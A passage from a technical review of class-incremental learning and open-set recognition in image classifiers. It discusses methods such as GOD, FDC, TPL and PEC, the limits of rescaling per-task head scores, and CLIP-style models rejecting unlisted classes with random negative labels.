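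Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first, a cross-entropy loss on the cosines, pulls each picture towards its own anchor and away from the task's other anchors. The second, ArcFace, comes from face recognition and adds a fixed margin to the angle between a picture and its correct anchor before computing the loss. With a margin of 20°, a picture 30° from its anchor is treated as 50° away. Its cosine drops from 0.87 to 0.64, so training keeps pulling it closer, and each class ends up as a tight cluster.

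Suppose the features of a cat photo lie 20° from the cat anchor, with a cosine of 0.94. In the car-and-truck head, the photo's features might lie at right angles to both anchors, with a cosine of 0 for each. A softmax within that head would give each class 50%, whereas GOD compares 0.94 with 0 directly. But neither loss uses pictures from other tasks, so nothing in the training of the car-and-truck head puts cats at right angles to its anchors, and a cat could land close to one of them.

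Jia and colleagues tested how often the system would choose the wrong head, using two tasks from Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of car models, and two from ImageNet-R. For each picture, they subtracted the wrong task's highest confidence from the right task's, so a negative gap means the system would choose the wrong head. An ordinary linear classifier and one based on learned cosines produced many negative gaps, and most of their positive gaps were close to zero. GOD produced far fewer negative gaps and larger positive ones. The results are shown in histograms without counts. The share of negative gaps is better evidence than the size of the gaps, because size also depends on the scale of the scores.

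In the full system, GOD adds small trainable parts to a frozen vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection with thousands of classes. After the first task, the parts in the first nine layers stay fixed, and each task gets its own parts in the last three. The system first scores the classes using a running average of the task-specific parts, then recomputes the features for the tasks that the three highest-scoring classes belong to. The table gives accuracy over all classes after the last task. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers.

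| | GOD | Best other method | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 89.5% | 89.2% | 0.3 |
| ImageNet-A, 10 tasks | 59.4% | 58.8% | 0.6 |
| ImageNet-A, 5 tasks | 64.0% | 62.3% | 1.7 |
| ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | 79.2% | 77.6% | 1.6 |
| ImageNet-R, 5 tasks | 81.6% | 78.5% | 3.1 |
| Stanford Cars, 10 tasks | 66.8% | 61.8% | 5.0 |
| Stanford Cars, 5 tasks | 77.9% | 71.5% | 6.4 |

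Jia and colleagues report that on Stanford Cars in ten tasks, GOD beat a method that reached 60.3% by 6.5 points, but another method reached 61.8%. They used a single random seed, so the margins on CIFAR-100 may be chance. The margins on Stanford Cars are harder to attribute to chance. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference between the two datasets to the pre-trained features, which already separate the classes of CIFAR-100 well but not similar models of car.

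It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the anchors and tight clusters, because GOD also differs from competing methods in its task-specific parts and its random projection of the features. Plots of 20 car classes show compact, well-separated clusters only when both losses and the projection are used, but all 20 classes are known, so the plots do not show where inputs from unknown classes fall.

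### The theorem behind GOD

Jia and colleagues derive their two aims, classes far apart and tight clusters, from a theorem. They score an input x by

S(x) = Σ exp(−½ d(x, μ_c)²),

where the sum runs over the task's classes, μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and d is the Mahalanobis distance. The separation D is the average score of the task's own inputs minus the average score of foreign ones. With k known classes and a single foreign class whose average is ν, the theorem states that

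D ≤ (k/2) · d(ν, μ₀) + ½ Σ d(μ₀, μ_c),

where μ₀ is the known average nearest to ν. Moving the known classes apart increases the distances in the sum. Tightening the clusters increases every distance, because Mahalanobis distance is relative to the spread within classes. Both changes raise the right-hand side, and Jia and colleagues take this as a reason to expect better rejection.

But the right-hand side is only an upper bound on D, so increasing it need not increase D. Suppose a head has learned cats and dogs, whose clusters have the same shape and lie 10 units apart, and the features of foxes coincide with those of cats. The bound is 5, but D is 0 because foxes score exactly as cats do. Training that moves cats and dogs 20 units apart doubles the bound to 10 and leaves D at 0. Both bounds are uninformative anyway, because each exponential is at most 1 and so D can't exceed 2 with two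 known classes.

A theorem supporting the method would need a lower bound on D, which requires an assumption about where foreign inputs fall. Jia and colleagues also claim to prove that their geometry guarantees perfect rejection. Any such proof needs an assumption of this kind, because a fox image with the same features as a cat image gets the same score, however tight the clusters are.

Researchers disagree about whether tight clusters help in practice. In the late stages of ordinary training, each class's features tend to converge towards a single point and the class averages spread out evenly, a pattern called neural collapse. GOD imposes this arrangement from the beginning. *BootOOD* (2025) treats neural collapse as an advantage because it gives known-class features very similar lengths. It trains artificial outliers to have shorter features that point in other directions. *Beyond the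 Class Subspace* (2026), however, cites a finding by Haas and others that features close to neural collapse make unfamiliar inputs harder to separate, and that scaling features to a common length only partly fixes this. GOD does scale its features, which may protect it from some of the harm, but scaling also discards the length that *BootOOD* uses as a signal.

### Reading existing features more carefully

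If the features still hold evidence about the right task, a system may be able to use it without retraining. Feature Distribution Calibration (FDC), which Xu, Zhou and colleagues describe in *Distribution-Conditioned Task Routing for Class-Incremental Learning*, is designed to do this in systems whose heads share one network. It corrects each head's highest logit in three ways, using statistics it collects when the system learns the task.

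It begins with the directions in which a task's training features vary most, keeping just enough of them to account for 75% of the variation. Features outside these directions tended to raise a head's logits for foreign inputs and did little for its own, so FDC halves their contribution. If Π projects onto the task's main directions, the head's weights W become

W − ½ W(I − Π).

In the next correction, FDC subtracts the task's average features from the input's and computes the share of the difference's squared length that lies outside those directions. It then compares how likely this share would be for one of the task's own inputs and for a foreign one. It sets the reference for foreign inputs by measuring later tasks' training pictures against the earlier tasks' statistics as those pictures arrive. FDC therefore gets negative examples without storing pictures, though it uses them only to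 set the reference and the strength of the correction.

Lastly, FDC finds each task's class average that is most similar to the input. It raises the task's score if this similarity is higher than usual for that task's training pictures, and lowers it otherwise. The corrections for residual share and similarity can each move the score by at most one standard deviation of the head's highest logit on its own training data.

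For the earlier cat photo, head A gives a cat logit of 4 and head B gives a car logit of 6. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for both heads, and 2 of head B's 6 points come from outside its main directions, while none of head A's do. Halving those 2 points lowers head B's score to 5. If the residual share looks typical of head A's task, it may add 0.8 to head A's score, and if it looks atypical of head B's task, it may subtract 0.7 from head B's. If the photo is as similar to the average cat as training cats usually are, head A's score then stays the same. An unusually low similarity to the average car might subtract another 0.8 from head B's score. The final scores are 4.8 for head A and 3.5 for head B, so the system answers "cat".

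Xu and colleagues tested each correction on a simple baseline that adds a small trainable update for every task. The table gives the gains in final accuracy, in percentage points. They used 300 classes from OmniBenchmark, a varied collection.

| Corrections used | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | CUB birds | OmniBenchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main directions only | 0.9 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
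| Residual share only | 2.8 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Class similarity only | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 8.1 | 4.8 |
| All three | 4.3 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 10.9 | 6.4 |

They also applied FDC to eight other learning systems on the same five collections. Accuracy rose in all 40 cases, by 4.39 points on average. They had used these same results to choose which parts of FDC to switch on for each system, which makes the consistent improvement less impressive. With every part switched on for every system, the average gain was similar, at 4.45 points, but accuracy rose in only 35 of the 40 cases.

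These gains count against a strict version of the view that the features are to blame. FDC does not change the trained network, so the evidence it uses was already available, and the heads were not using it. Some of that evidence comes from the original pre-trained network, which FDC uses alongside the adapted one. But with statistics from the adapted network alone, FDC still achieved 66% of the full gain on CIFAR-100 and a larger share on the other four datasets. Accuracy remains well below the level reached when the task is known.

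The tests are also easier than the aeroplane, cat and truck example in one respect. The shared network had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and then trained on every task in turn, so foreign inputs were new only to the head that scored them.

### Comparing a task with the other tasks

FDC's residual correction tests whether an input looks more like one task than like the others. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2023) introduces TPL, a method built on this comparison. Let p_t(x) be how common an input x is in task t, and q_t(x) how common it is in the other tasks. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test for telling the two sources apart uses the ratio p_t(x) / q_t(x). Lin and colleagues also prove that this test gives the highest possible AUROC.

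A detector that uses only p_t can rank inputs in the wrong order. In Lin and colleagues' example, a task's inputs and the other tasks' inputs both follow bell curves around 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 respectively. The value 0 is more common in the task than the value 1. Yet the ratio of the task's density to the other tasks' density is only 0.1 at 0 and about 3 × 10²⁰ at 1, because the other tasks almost never produce a 1. Narasimhan and colleagues' rule for abstaining uses the same kind of ratio, but the difficulty there was that nobody knows what unseen classes look like. In class-incremental learning, a few stored examples can represent the other tasks' classes.

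TPL trains each task's model with an extra class made up of stored pictures from earlier tasks, and drops that class at test time. It estimates p_t from the input's Mahalanobis distance to the task's nearest class average, and q_t from the input's distance to the nearest stored examples from other tasks. An input scores high for a task if it lies close to that task's classes and far from other tasks' stored examples. TPL combines this score with the head's highest logit so that either can make the total high. It then turns the totals into task probabilities with a softmax and multiplies them by the probabilities within each task.

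TPL averaged 76.2% final accuracy over five benchmarks when it used a transformer pre-trained on ImageNet with the classes that resembled the test classes removed. The best earlier system, ROW, reached 73.7%, and a network trained on all classes together reached 81.3%. HAT with ordinary heads, which TPL builds on, reached 63.4%. Adding only the highest logit as a task score raised that to 68.7%, and adding only the likelihood ratio raised it to 71.3%. Halving the number of stored examples lowered TPL's accuracy by less than one point. Without pre-training, TPL averaged 57.5%, against 54.2% for the next best system.

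The ratio doesn't help where two tasks have the same features, since it is then the same for both. It also depends on every input belonging to one of the learned tasks. A bird far from every learned class is also far from the stored examples, and TPL's formula counts that distance in favour of each task.

### A separate model for each class

GOD, FDC and TPL all start from networks trained to tell classes apart. *Prediction Error-based Classification for Class-Incremental Learning* (Zając, Tuytelaars and van de Ven, 2023) avoids such training. Its method, PEC, gives each class its own small network, the student. Each student is trained, only on pictures of its own class, to reproduce the output of one shared network, the teacher, whose weights are random and never change. At test time, PEC picks the class whose student's output is closest to the teacher's.

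If the cat student misses the teacher's output by 0.02 on a new photo, the dog student by 0.05 and the car student by 0.30, the method classifies the photo as a cat. The teacher's output, which has no meaning of its own, gives each student a task it can do well only on inputs similar to its training inputs. The cat student's training includes no cars, so it doesn't push the student to drop features merely because they fail to separate cats from cars. Later classes can't change the student's weights, so the method also works when classes arrive one at a time.

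Zając and colleagues relate the error to a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. If we observe a function drawn from it at a class's training inputs, we can compute how uncertain the function's value remains at a new input x. This uncertainty is small near the training inputs and larger away from them. Zając and colleagues cite a proof that a student's squared error, averaged over all possible teachers, is at least this uncertainty. They also prove that, under technical assumptions, a student's average error on its own class falls towards a small value as the number of examples grows.

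Unlike GOD's theorem, this result gives a lower bound on the error for foreign inputs, which a guarantee of rejection requires. But the bound is low for foreign inputs that resemble the class, and it holds for an average over random functions, while PEC uses a single random network. Zając and colleagues note that their theory doesn't quantify the effect of replacing the Gaussian process with a network.

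In demanding tests where each system saw every training picture only once, PEC beat every method that stores no old examples and most of those that store a moderate number, on image collections from handwritten digits to miniImageNet. These tests measured accuracy among learned classes. In principle, PEC could also reject an unseen class, because all the errors can be large at once. However, its students have only one hidden layer and may respond more to the general look of a picture than to what it shows. Comparing errors across students also assumes that classes are about equally hard to learn. A class with very varied pictures could have a higher error even on its own inputs.

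Li and colleagues object more broadly to modelling the known data instead of classifying it. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each class's features in an ImageNet network, then deliberately made the fit worse by simplifying the shapes. Detection of unseen classes improved steadily as the fit got worse. As in Lin and colleagues' bell-curve example, knowing how common an input is among known classes is not enough to tell whether it is more common elsewhere.

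### Whether a good classifier is enough

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that networks that classify known classes more accurately are usually also better at detecting unseen ones. The view that features are to blame suggests that a network could improve at the first task without improving at the second. The researchers trained networks by three methods on several small image benchmarks, holding out some of the classes. Accuracy on the known classes correlated at 0.95 with AUROC for detecting the held-out ones. For networks of many designs trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 when the unseen classes were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were not. Within a single family of networks, it was at least 0.99 in both cases.

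They then deliberately improved the classifier with longer training, more varied distortions of the training pictures and softer labels. On Tiny-ImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unseen classes, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 84.2% and AUROC from 68.9% to 83.0%. Part of the AUROC gain came from using the largest logit as the score instead of confidence. In published comparisons, the plain classifier had an AUROC of only 57.7%, because it had trained for just 30 passes through the data. Across six benchmarks, the improved classifier averaged slightly better than the best specialised methods, so part of the progress reported for those methods came from a weak baseline.

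Vaze and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that better classifiers should be better calibrated and so less confident on unseen classes, but this is weak because calibration concerns only the training distribution. The second is based on the finding that the features of known-class pictures grew much longer during training than those of unseen-class pictures. Longer features lower the loss on easy pictures, while the features of hard pictures stay closer to zero, and unseen-class pictures tend to behave like hard ones. The largest logit reflects feature length, but softmax removes much of that information.

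Li and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion and call the use of such classifiers to detect unseen classes "fundamentally flawed". To estimate how much information the features lack, they trained a simple linear classifier on labelled features from ImageNet and an outside collection to tell the two apart, which no real user could do. They treat its errors as unavoidable for any method based on those features, and some always remained on difficult collections. A more flexible classifier might have found differences that a linear one misses, so their estimate may be too high.

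The same experiments revealed a second kind of error, in which the features differ but the detector has no way to pick out the differences that matter. When Li and colleagues used the outside pictures to choose the most useful feature directions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. For the two transformers they tested, this closed nearly the whole gap to the linear classifier. The directions that worked best for one outside collection made detection worse on others. TPL partly avoids this difficulty because it can use stored examples from the other tasks to identify the differences that matter, but no such examples exist for classes that nobody has collected.

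The two papers' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Li and colleagues also compared 54 networks and found that detection improved almost in line with accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Vaze and colleagues' harder tests produced enough detection errors to be consistent with the failures that Li and colleagues describe. With the largest logit as the score, the AUROC on unseen bird species fell from 88% for dissimilar species to 79% for similar ones. On ImageNet it fell from 79% to 73%, although the network classified 79% of known-class pictures correctly.

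A correlation across networks shows that better training tends to help on average over many unseen classes, but the features of a particular unseen class can still overlap those of a known one, as the dogs' did in a network that was 95% accurate. That network only had to separate three classes, which it could do with few features. Training on more classes, including similar ones, tends to produce finer distinctions, some of which will also set unseen classes apart. The effect on users depends on which unseen classes turn up. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three outside collections and found that a confidence threshold that kept 95% of ImageNet pictures also let through 66.5% of the outside ones on average.

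## Whether rescaling the scores is enough

When heads score highest on inputs that belong to other heads, the cause may be that their scores are on different scales, or that they respond to the wrong things in the input. A few well-chosen numbers should correct the scales, but no such numbers can fix a problem in the weights or the features. Rescaling here means replacing each score with an increasing function of that score alone. The function may differ between heads, but it can't use the input itself.

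### What rescaling can and cannot change

Dividing all logits by the same temperature never changes the predicted class, and applying an increasing function to a single detector's scores never changes its AUROC, because both keep the scores in order. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of corrections made after training, states more generally that a correction that never maps two different outputs to the same one leaves the refinement error unchanged. Refinement error is the part of the loss that would remain even after perfect calibration.

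Rescaling can still bring confidence closer to accuracy, but mainly on data like those used to fit it. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) fitted a temperature on familiar subtypes of each class and applied it to unseen subtypes of the same classes, so a correct label was still available. The calibration error on unseen subtypes fell from 21.7% to 17.8% on one dataset and from 19.3% to 8.3% on another. On familiar subtypes it was 1.4% on both datasets. Vector scaling, a more flexible correction, did best on the familiar subtypes and worst on the unseen ones, possibly because it overfitted.

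An offset for each head can do something that a shared temperature can't, which is to change which head wins. But it changes the gap between two heads by the same amount for every input. In the earlier example with a cat-and-dog head and a car-and-truck head, the top logits were:

| | Head A (cats and dogs) | Head B (cars and trucks) | Head B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photo | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Car photo | 5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

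No single offset classifies both images correctly, because the user must lower head B's scores by more than 2 to get the cat right but by less than 1.5 to keep the car right. With two heads, the offset sets a threshold on head B's lead over the other head, so it works only as well as that lead separates the two tasks.

Scaling the logits as well as shifting them gives the user more freedom. If the user multiplies head B's logits by 3 and subtracts 14.25, its score for the cat becomes 3.75, which is below 4, and its score for the car becomes 5.25, which is above 5. Both answers are now right. This is possible because head B gave the car a higher score than the cat.

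Suppose instead that head B had given the car only 5.5. The correction would then have to move 6 below 4 and 5.5 above 5, which would reverse the order of head B's two scores. Rescaling head A as well would not help, since it also ranks the two photos wrongly. For any one pair of inputs from different tasks, rescaling can make both answers right if and only if at least one head ranks the pair correctly. A real system needs the same rescaling to work for thousands of inputs at once, which is much harder.

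### Tests on separately trained heads

*Distribution-Conditioned Task Routing for Class-Incremental Learning* includes two tests directly relevant to this question. Xu and colleagues ran both on the simple baseline described earlier, a pre-trained vision transformer with a small update and a new head for each task.

In one test, the system was given each input's task and had to choose only among that task's classes. The network and heads were unchanged, so any forgetting remained. Knowing the task removed about 80% of the errors on average over five datasets, so most of the errors came from the competition between heads.

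The other test asked whether unequal scales caused the wrong choices. It replaced each head's top logit s with

(s − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that head's top logit on its own training data. Accuracy changed by +0.35 points on CIFAR-100, −0.02 on ImageNet-A, −0.79 on ImageNet-R, −0.54 on CUB birds and +0.11 on OmniBenchmark. Only the loss on ImageNet-R was larger than its standard deviation over three runs. On the same system, Feature Distribution Calibration, which also uses the input's features, gained between 3.6 and 10.9 points.

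This is good evidence against the simplest form of the scale explanation, but it doesn't rule out every rescaling. Standardisation uses only a head's scores on its own classes. Suppose two heads both average 10 on their own inputs, with a standard deviation of 2, but head A averages 5 on foreign inputs and head B averages 9. Standardisation adjusts both heads identically, although head B will be chosen for far more foreign inputs. Lowering head B's scores could help, but the user would need foreign examples to discover that.

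Kim and colleagues used such examples in their 2022 experiments to make the heads' outputs comparable. They replaced the outputs f of head k with α_k · f + β_k, and chose α_k and β_k for each head by minimising cross-entropy over all classes on stored pictures. They stored 200 pictures for the digits and CIFAR-10, and 2,000 for the other collections.

The next table shows merged accuracy before and after this correction for the two systems that use CSI. The "gap closed" columns compare the gain with the gap between merged accuracy and accuracy when the task is known. An increasing rescaling of whole heads cannot raise merged accuracy above accuracy when the task is known, because it never changes which class scores highest within a head.

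| | HAT with CSI | Gap closed | SupSup with CSI | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 5 tasks | 94.4% → 96.9% | 45% | 80.7% → 81.0% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 87.8% → 88.0% | 2% | 86.0% → 87.3% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 63.3% → 65.2% | 7% | 65.1% → 65.2% | under 1% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 54.6% → 58.0% | 9% | 60.2% → 60.5% | 1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 5 tasks | 45.7% → 51.7% | 26% | 48.9% → 49.2% | 2% |
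| Tiny-ImageNet, 10 tasks | 47.1% → 47.6% | 2% | 45.7% → 46.2% | 2% |

Accuracy rose in every case, by 0.1 to 6.0 points. HAT gained 2.4 points on average and SupSup 0.5, and most of SupSup's gains were no larger than the variation between runs. The correction closed almost half the gap on digits with HAT and a quarter on Tiny-ImageNet split into five tasks, but about a tenth or less everywhere else. The benefit is hard to predict, since HAT gained 6.0 points on Tiny-ImageNet split into five tasks and only 0.5 when it was split into ten.

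The result also depends on how the system chooses its answer. Kim and colleagues tried another rule that applies a separate softmax to each head. The offsets β_k then cancel out, so only the scales can affect the answer. Under this rule, the corrected systems were less accurate than the uncorrected ones in four of twelve cases, by up to 2.7 points on the digits. The scales and offsets had been fitted for a softmax over all classes, so fitting them for the new rule might have worked better.

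The two studies are compatible. Kim and colleagues trained their networks from scratch and used examples from every task to fit the correction, while Xu and colleagues used a pre-trained network and only each head's own data. Either difference may explain the larger gains in the earlier study. Even when the correction was fitted with examples from other tasks, rescaling left most of the routing errors in place.

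### Retraining the heads on the same features

A user can also keep the features and retrain the output weights of all heads together. This goes beyond rescaling because it changes which features raise a class's score. *SLCA* (2023) does this for pre-trained networks. It trains each task's output weights separately and later aligns them all with a cross-entropy loss on normalised logits.

Xu and colleagues tested a similar alignment step on InfLoRA, a system that adds small updates to the same pre-trained transformer. The step lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 but raised it by 1.6 on ImageNet-R, 5.2 on OmniBenchmark, 7.2 on ImageNet-A and 11.8 on CUB birds. The average gain was 5.1 points, whereas standardisation lowered the average by 0.2 points on a closely related system. In these networks, the features contained evidence about the right task, but the heads weighted it badly.

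In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) found the same kind of gap in systems that replay stored examples. They froze the features and trained a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on them. A small store of examples kept old classes separable by the probe, but the system's own output layer needed a much larger store to classify them well. With few examples, many boundaries classify every stored picture correctly, but most of those boundaries are wrong for new pictures.

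This gives rescaling a practical advantage. A user with 20 stored pictures per class can estimate two numbers per head fairly reliably, but may not be able to do the same for thousands of output weights.

Even an output layer trained on all the data can't use a distinction that the features don't capture. Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, tested how much this affects accuracy. In their illustration, colour separates the classes within each task, but only shape separates one task from another. A network that is never trained to compare classes from different tasks can therefore do well in training without learning shape.

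They trained two versions of a 32-layer network on CIFAR-100, both with stored examples. One used a single softmax over all classes, and the other a separate softmax for each task. They then froze the features of both networks and retrained each output layer on a balanced store of examples from all classes. The table shows final accuracy for different store sizes.

| | Features trained across tasks | Features trained within tasks |
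|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, all pictures stored | 66.8% | 56.6% |
| 20 tasks, all pictures stored | 67.0% | 51.8% |
| 10 tasks, 20 pictures per class | 40.6% | 34.8% |
| 20 tasks, 20 pictures per class | 34.2% | 26.8% |
| 10 tasks, 5 pictures per class | 19.1% | 20.1% |
| 20 tasks, 5 pictures per class | 12.5% | 15.1% |

With every picture available, the network trained within tasks was 10 points behind with ten tasks and 15 with twenty. Both output layers had trained on all classes together, so mismatched heads can't explain the difference, and rescaling the scores would not remove it.

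Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues, however, caution against blaming these missing features for most of the loss. The network trained within tasks lost 22 points with ten tasks and 25 with twenty when the store was reduced from all pictures to 20 per class. They suggest that tasks learned with little old data benefit less from each other. With five pictures per class, training across tasks was slightly worse than training within them.

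Hess, Jha and colleagues (*Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, 2026) found that training on parts of the data separately can weaken a network's features even when every part contains every class. They divided image collections at random into four parts and trained a network on one part after another. To rule out forgetting, they saved a copy of the network after each part and trained a linear probe on the features of all the copies. A network that kept training on all the data seen so far still produced better features.

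They also built a small example with handwritten digits. The training tasks were to tell odd digits from even ones in clean pictures and small digits from large ones in noisy pictures. The test was to tell odd from even in noisy pictures. Joint training did better than the saved copies, even though the copies had forgotten nothing. The network had learned to cope with noise when judging size but could not use that skill to tell odd from even.

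### Why one constant worked after fine-tuning

These results seem to conflict with those of Mai and colleagues, who recovered much of the accuracy on absent classes by adding one constant to those classes' logits. The results probably differ because the absent and fine-tuned classes had once been trained together under one softmax, while separate heads never shared a scale, but no experiment has isolated that difference.

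The equations of training support using an offset to correct the scores. In each step of gradient descent, the changes to the output weights sum to zero over all classes that share a softmax, because the probabilities sum to 1 and exactly one class is the label. So when fine-tuning pushes the absent classes' weights away from the training features, the fine-tuned classes' weights together move towards those features by the same total amount. This opens a gap between the two groups' scores, which is the kind of error an offset can correct.

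In a separate head, the movements cancel within the head, so its average output weights stay where they started, usually close to zero. Training therefore has no direct way to lift all its logits above another head's. (The invented logits in the two-head example ignore this constraint.) Heads can still differ in how far the top logit rises above the average, which depends on the input's features. An offset then has much less to correct. The argument is exact only for plain gradient descent. Adam, which Xu and colleagues used, adjusts each weight's step separately and may not preserve the sum.

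Lanzillotta and colleagues found some evidence that separate heads lack a common arrangement. Within each head, the class averages spread out evenly, as neural collapse predicts, but their lengths and directions varied across heads. Rescaling could compensate for some of the variation in length, but not the variation in direction.

Other evidence suggests that separately trained heads can produce comparable logits without any shared training. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) measured the logits of heads trained independently, each with a yes-or-no loss. The mean logits drifted apart, but the spread within each head was usually at least as large as the distance between the means, so the highest logit could still pick a suitable head. The yes-or-no loss may partly explain this, because it makes a logit of 0 mean 50% in every head, while a softmax gives no fixed meaning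 to any single logit. Overlapping ranges don't prove that the system chooses the right head for each input.

Kim and colleagues' gains with HAT on digits and Tiny-ImageNet also count against a strict version of the inference. Those heads had never shared a softmax, yet rescaling each head's scores with just two numbers closed a substantial part of the gap.

Some of the contrast has a simpler explanation. Fine-tuning had created such an extreme bias that accuracy on absent ImageNet classes fell to 3.5%, which left a large error for a constant to correct. Separate heads may have no comparable bias towards one group. Mai and colleagues also had to balance two groups of classes, while Xu and colleagues had 10 or 20 heads.

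A model may eventually lose the ability to distinguish the absent classes, even if it once trained on them together. Lanzillotta and colleagues describe a limit of long training in which the features of classes with too few examples shrink towards zero and their output weights converge to constant vectors. If those vectors coincide, the model can no longer tell the absent classes apart, and adding a constant to their scores won't restore their order. Mai and colleagues likewise say that a constant is unlikely to be enough if fine-tuning has damaged the features or the relationships among absent classes.

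### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would start with one frozen network and one set of classes, divided into tasks, so that only the training of the heads differs. The experimenter would train three versions of the output layer:

- all classes together, under one softmax;
- each task's head separately, without examples from the other tasks;
- all classes together at first, followed by further training on only one task's classes.

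The third version reproduces the conditions of partial fine-tuning. It should be trained further until it has lost about as much accuracy as the separate heads, so that the problem is about the same size in both.

Each version would then receive the same corrections: an offset per head, standardisation on the head's own data, a fitted scale and offset, and a correction based on features. The experimenter should also choose the best offset and scale on the test data. No user could do that, but it would show whether a failure comes from the limits of rescaling or from poor estimates of the offset and scale.

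If the shared history explains why one constant worked, an offset should repair most of the damage in the third version and little in the second. If it repairs both equally well, the history doesn't matter, and the poor results with standardisation probably came from using only each head's own data. If the best scale and offset fail on the separate heads but the feature-based correction succeeds, the heads' weights are the cause of the problem.

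Repeating the experiment with networks trained across tasks and within tasks, as Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues did, would separate the effect of the heads from that of the features. No rescaling can recover accuracy that is still missing after the output layer has been retrained on all the data.

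## Whether large pre-trained models remove the problem

Most of the networks described so far learned a fixed set of classes from one collection of labelled pictures. Large pre-trained models are trained on much broader data. CLIP, for example, learned from a huge number of pictures paired with text, which probably included most everyday objects in some form. A model that has been trained on pictures of foxes should be less likely to label a fox as a dog.

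CLIP can also take on new classes without retraining. One network turns the picture into a vector v, and another turns a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into a vector u. The logit of class k is

z_k = 100 × cos(v, u_k),

and softmax turns the logits into probabilities as usual. To add a class, the user adds its name to the list.

Suppose the list contains only "cat" and "dog", and a photo of a fox has cosine similarities of 0.24 with "cat" and 0.27 with "dog". The logits are 24 and 27, so CLIP assigns "dog" a probability of 95%. If the user adds "fox" and its similarity is 0.31, CLIP answers "fox" with 98% confidence. An ordinary classifier would have needed labelled pictures of foxes to recognise them.

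### A list of names is still a closed set

Users of a vision-language model have to anticipate a class, such as foxes, to add its name to the list the model chooses from. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, argue that this list brings back the closed-set assumption, because softmax compares only the names on it. Unlisted classes are not necessarily unseen in the strict sense, since the model may have learned them well from many examples in pre-training.

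Miller and colleagues tested whether confidence could separate the right answers of six image-text models from the errors they make when the correct class is not an option. Each model classified 50,000 ImageNet photographs twice, once with all 1,000 class names and once without the photograph's own class. The models were right 62% to 78% of the time in the first run, and every answer in the second counted as wrong.

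Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, with an AUROC between 79% and 84%. At a threshold that kept 95% of CLIP's right answers, only 46% of the accepted answers were right. The figure was 55% for LanguageBind, the most accurate of the six models. At a threshold where 95% of the accepted answers were right, CLIP kept only 3% of its right answers and LanguageBind about 10%.

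Those percentages depend on the test's mix of inputs, half of which had no correct name on the list. The share of such inputs that pass the threshold doesn't depend on the mix. It works out at 69% for CLIP and 62% for LanguageBind, close to the 66.5% that Li and colleagues found for ordinary ImageNet classifiers, although the two tests used different pictures.

Some of the answers counted as errors may have been correct. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) relabelled the pictures of 625 ImageNet classes and found that 38% of the pictures showed objects from more than one class. If a picture shows both a T-shirt and sunglasses, "T-shirt" is still a correct answer after "sunglasses" is removed from the list. The test is also hard because many of the remaining names are closely related to the missing one.

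The raw cosine worked worse than confidence in all five models that allowed the comparison, even though it can be low for every name at once. For CLIP, the AUROC was 72% with the highest cosine and 80% with confidence.

### Labels for "none of these"

The list can also include names that stand for no class. Miller and colleagues added random strings such as "braxl" and rejected a picture if one of them scored highest. In the fox example, suppose the best random string has a cosine of 0.28 with the photo. It beats "dog" at 0.27, so the system rejects the fox. The system would still label a clear photo of a dog with a cosine of 0.30 for "dog", but it might reject a blurred one at 0.26.

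The table shows what happened when the list gained 2,500 random strings. Without them, every unlisted picture got a listed name.

| Model | Unlisted pictures still given a listed name | Accuracy when the right name is listed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 70% | 62.1% → 57.3% |
| ALIGN | 75% | 65.2% → 61.2% |
| CoCa | 69% | 63.4% → 58.2% |
| SigLIP | 52% | 75.7% → 69.0% |
| ImageBind | 46% | 76.8% → 68.4% |
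| LanguageBind | 42% | 78.5% → 69.1% |

Whether adding the strings is worthwhile depends on how often unlisted classes appear. Suppose a user acts on every answer, and a wrong answer harms them as much as a right one helps. For all six models, the strings are worth adding once about one input in seven comes from an unlisted class. The true break-even point is lower if the strings also catch some wrong answers on listed classes.

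A user who already applies a confidence threshold may gain less, because in some models the strings caught mainly errors that already had low confidence. At a threshold that kept 95% of right answers, the strings raised the share of accepted answers that were right from 53% to 66% for ImageBind, but only from 46% to 50% for CLIP.

Replacing the random strings with random vectors had erratic effects. With 2,500 vectors, SigLIP gave a listed name to fewer than 5% of pictures of unlisted classes, but its accuracy on listed classes fell from 76% to 21%. CoCa hardly changed. Some strings also caught far more errors than others, and Miller and colleagues suggest learning good negative labels instead of drawing them at random.

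Miller and colleagues took a step toward listing every noun in the dictionary by adding related names from WordNet, a large database of English words, to the models' list of classes. As the list grew, the models became less accurate on the original classes and worse at separating right answers from errors on pictures of unlisted classes. Each added name covers another class, but any picture can also be wrongly matched to it.

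### Confidence after fine-tuning on some of the classes

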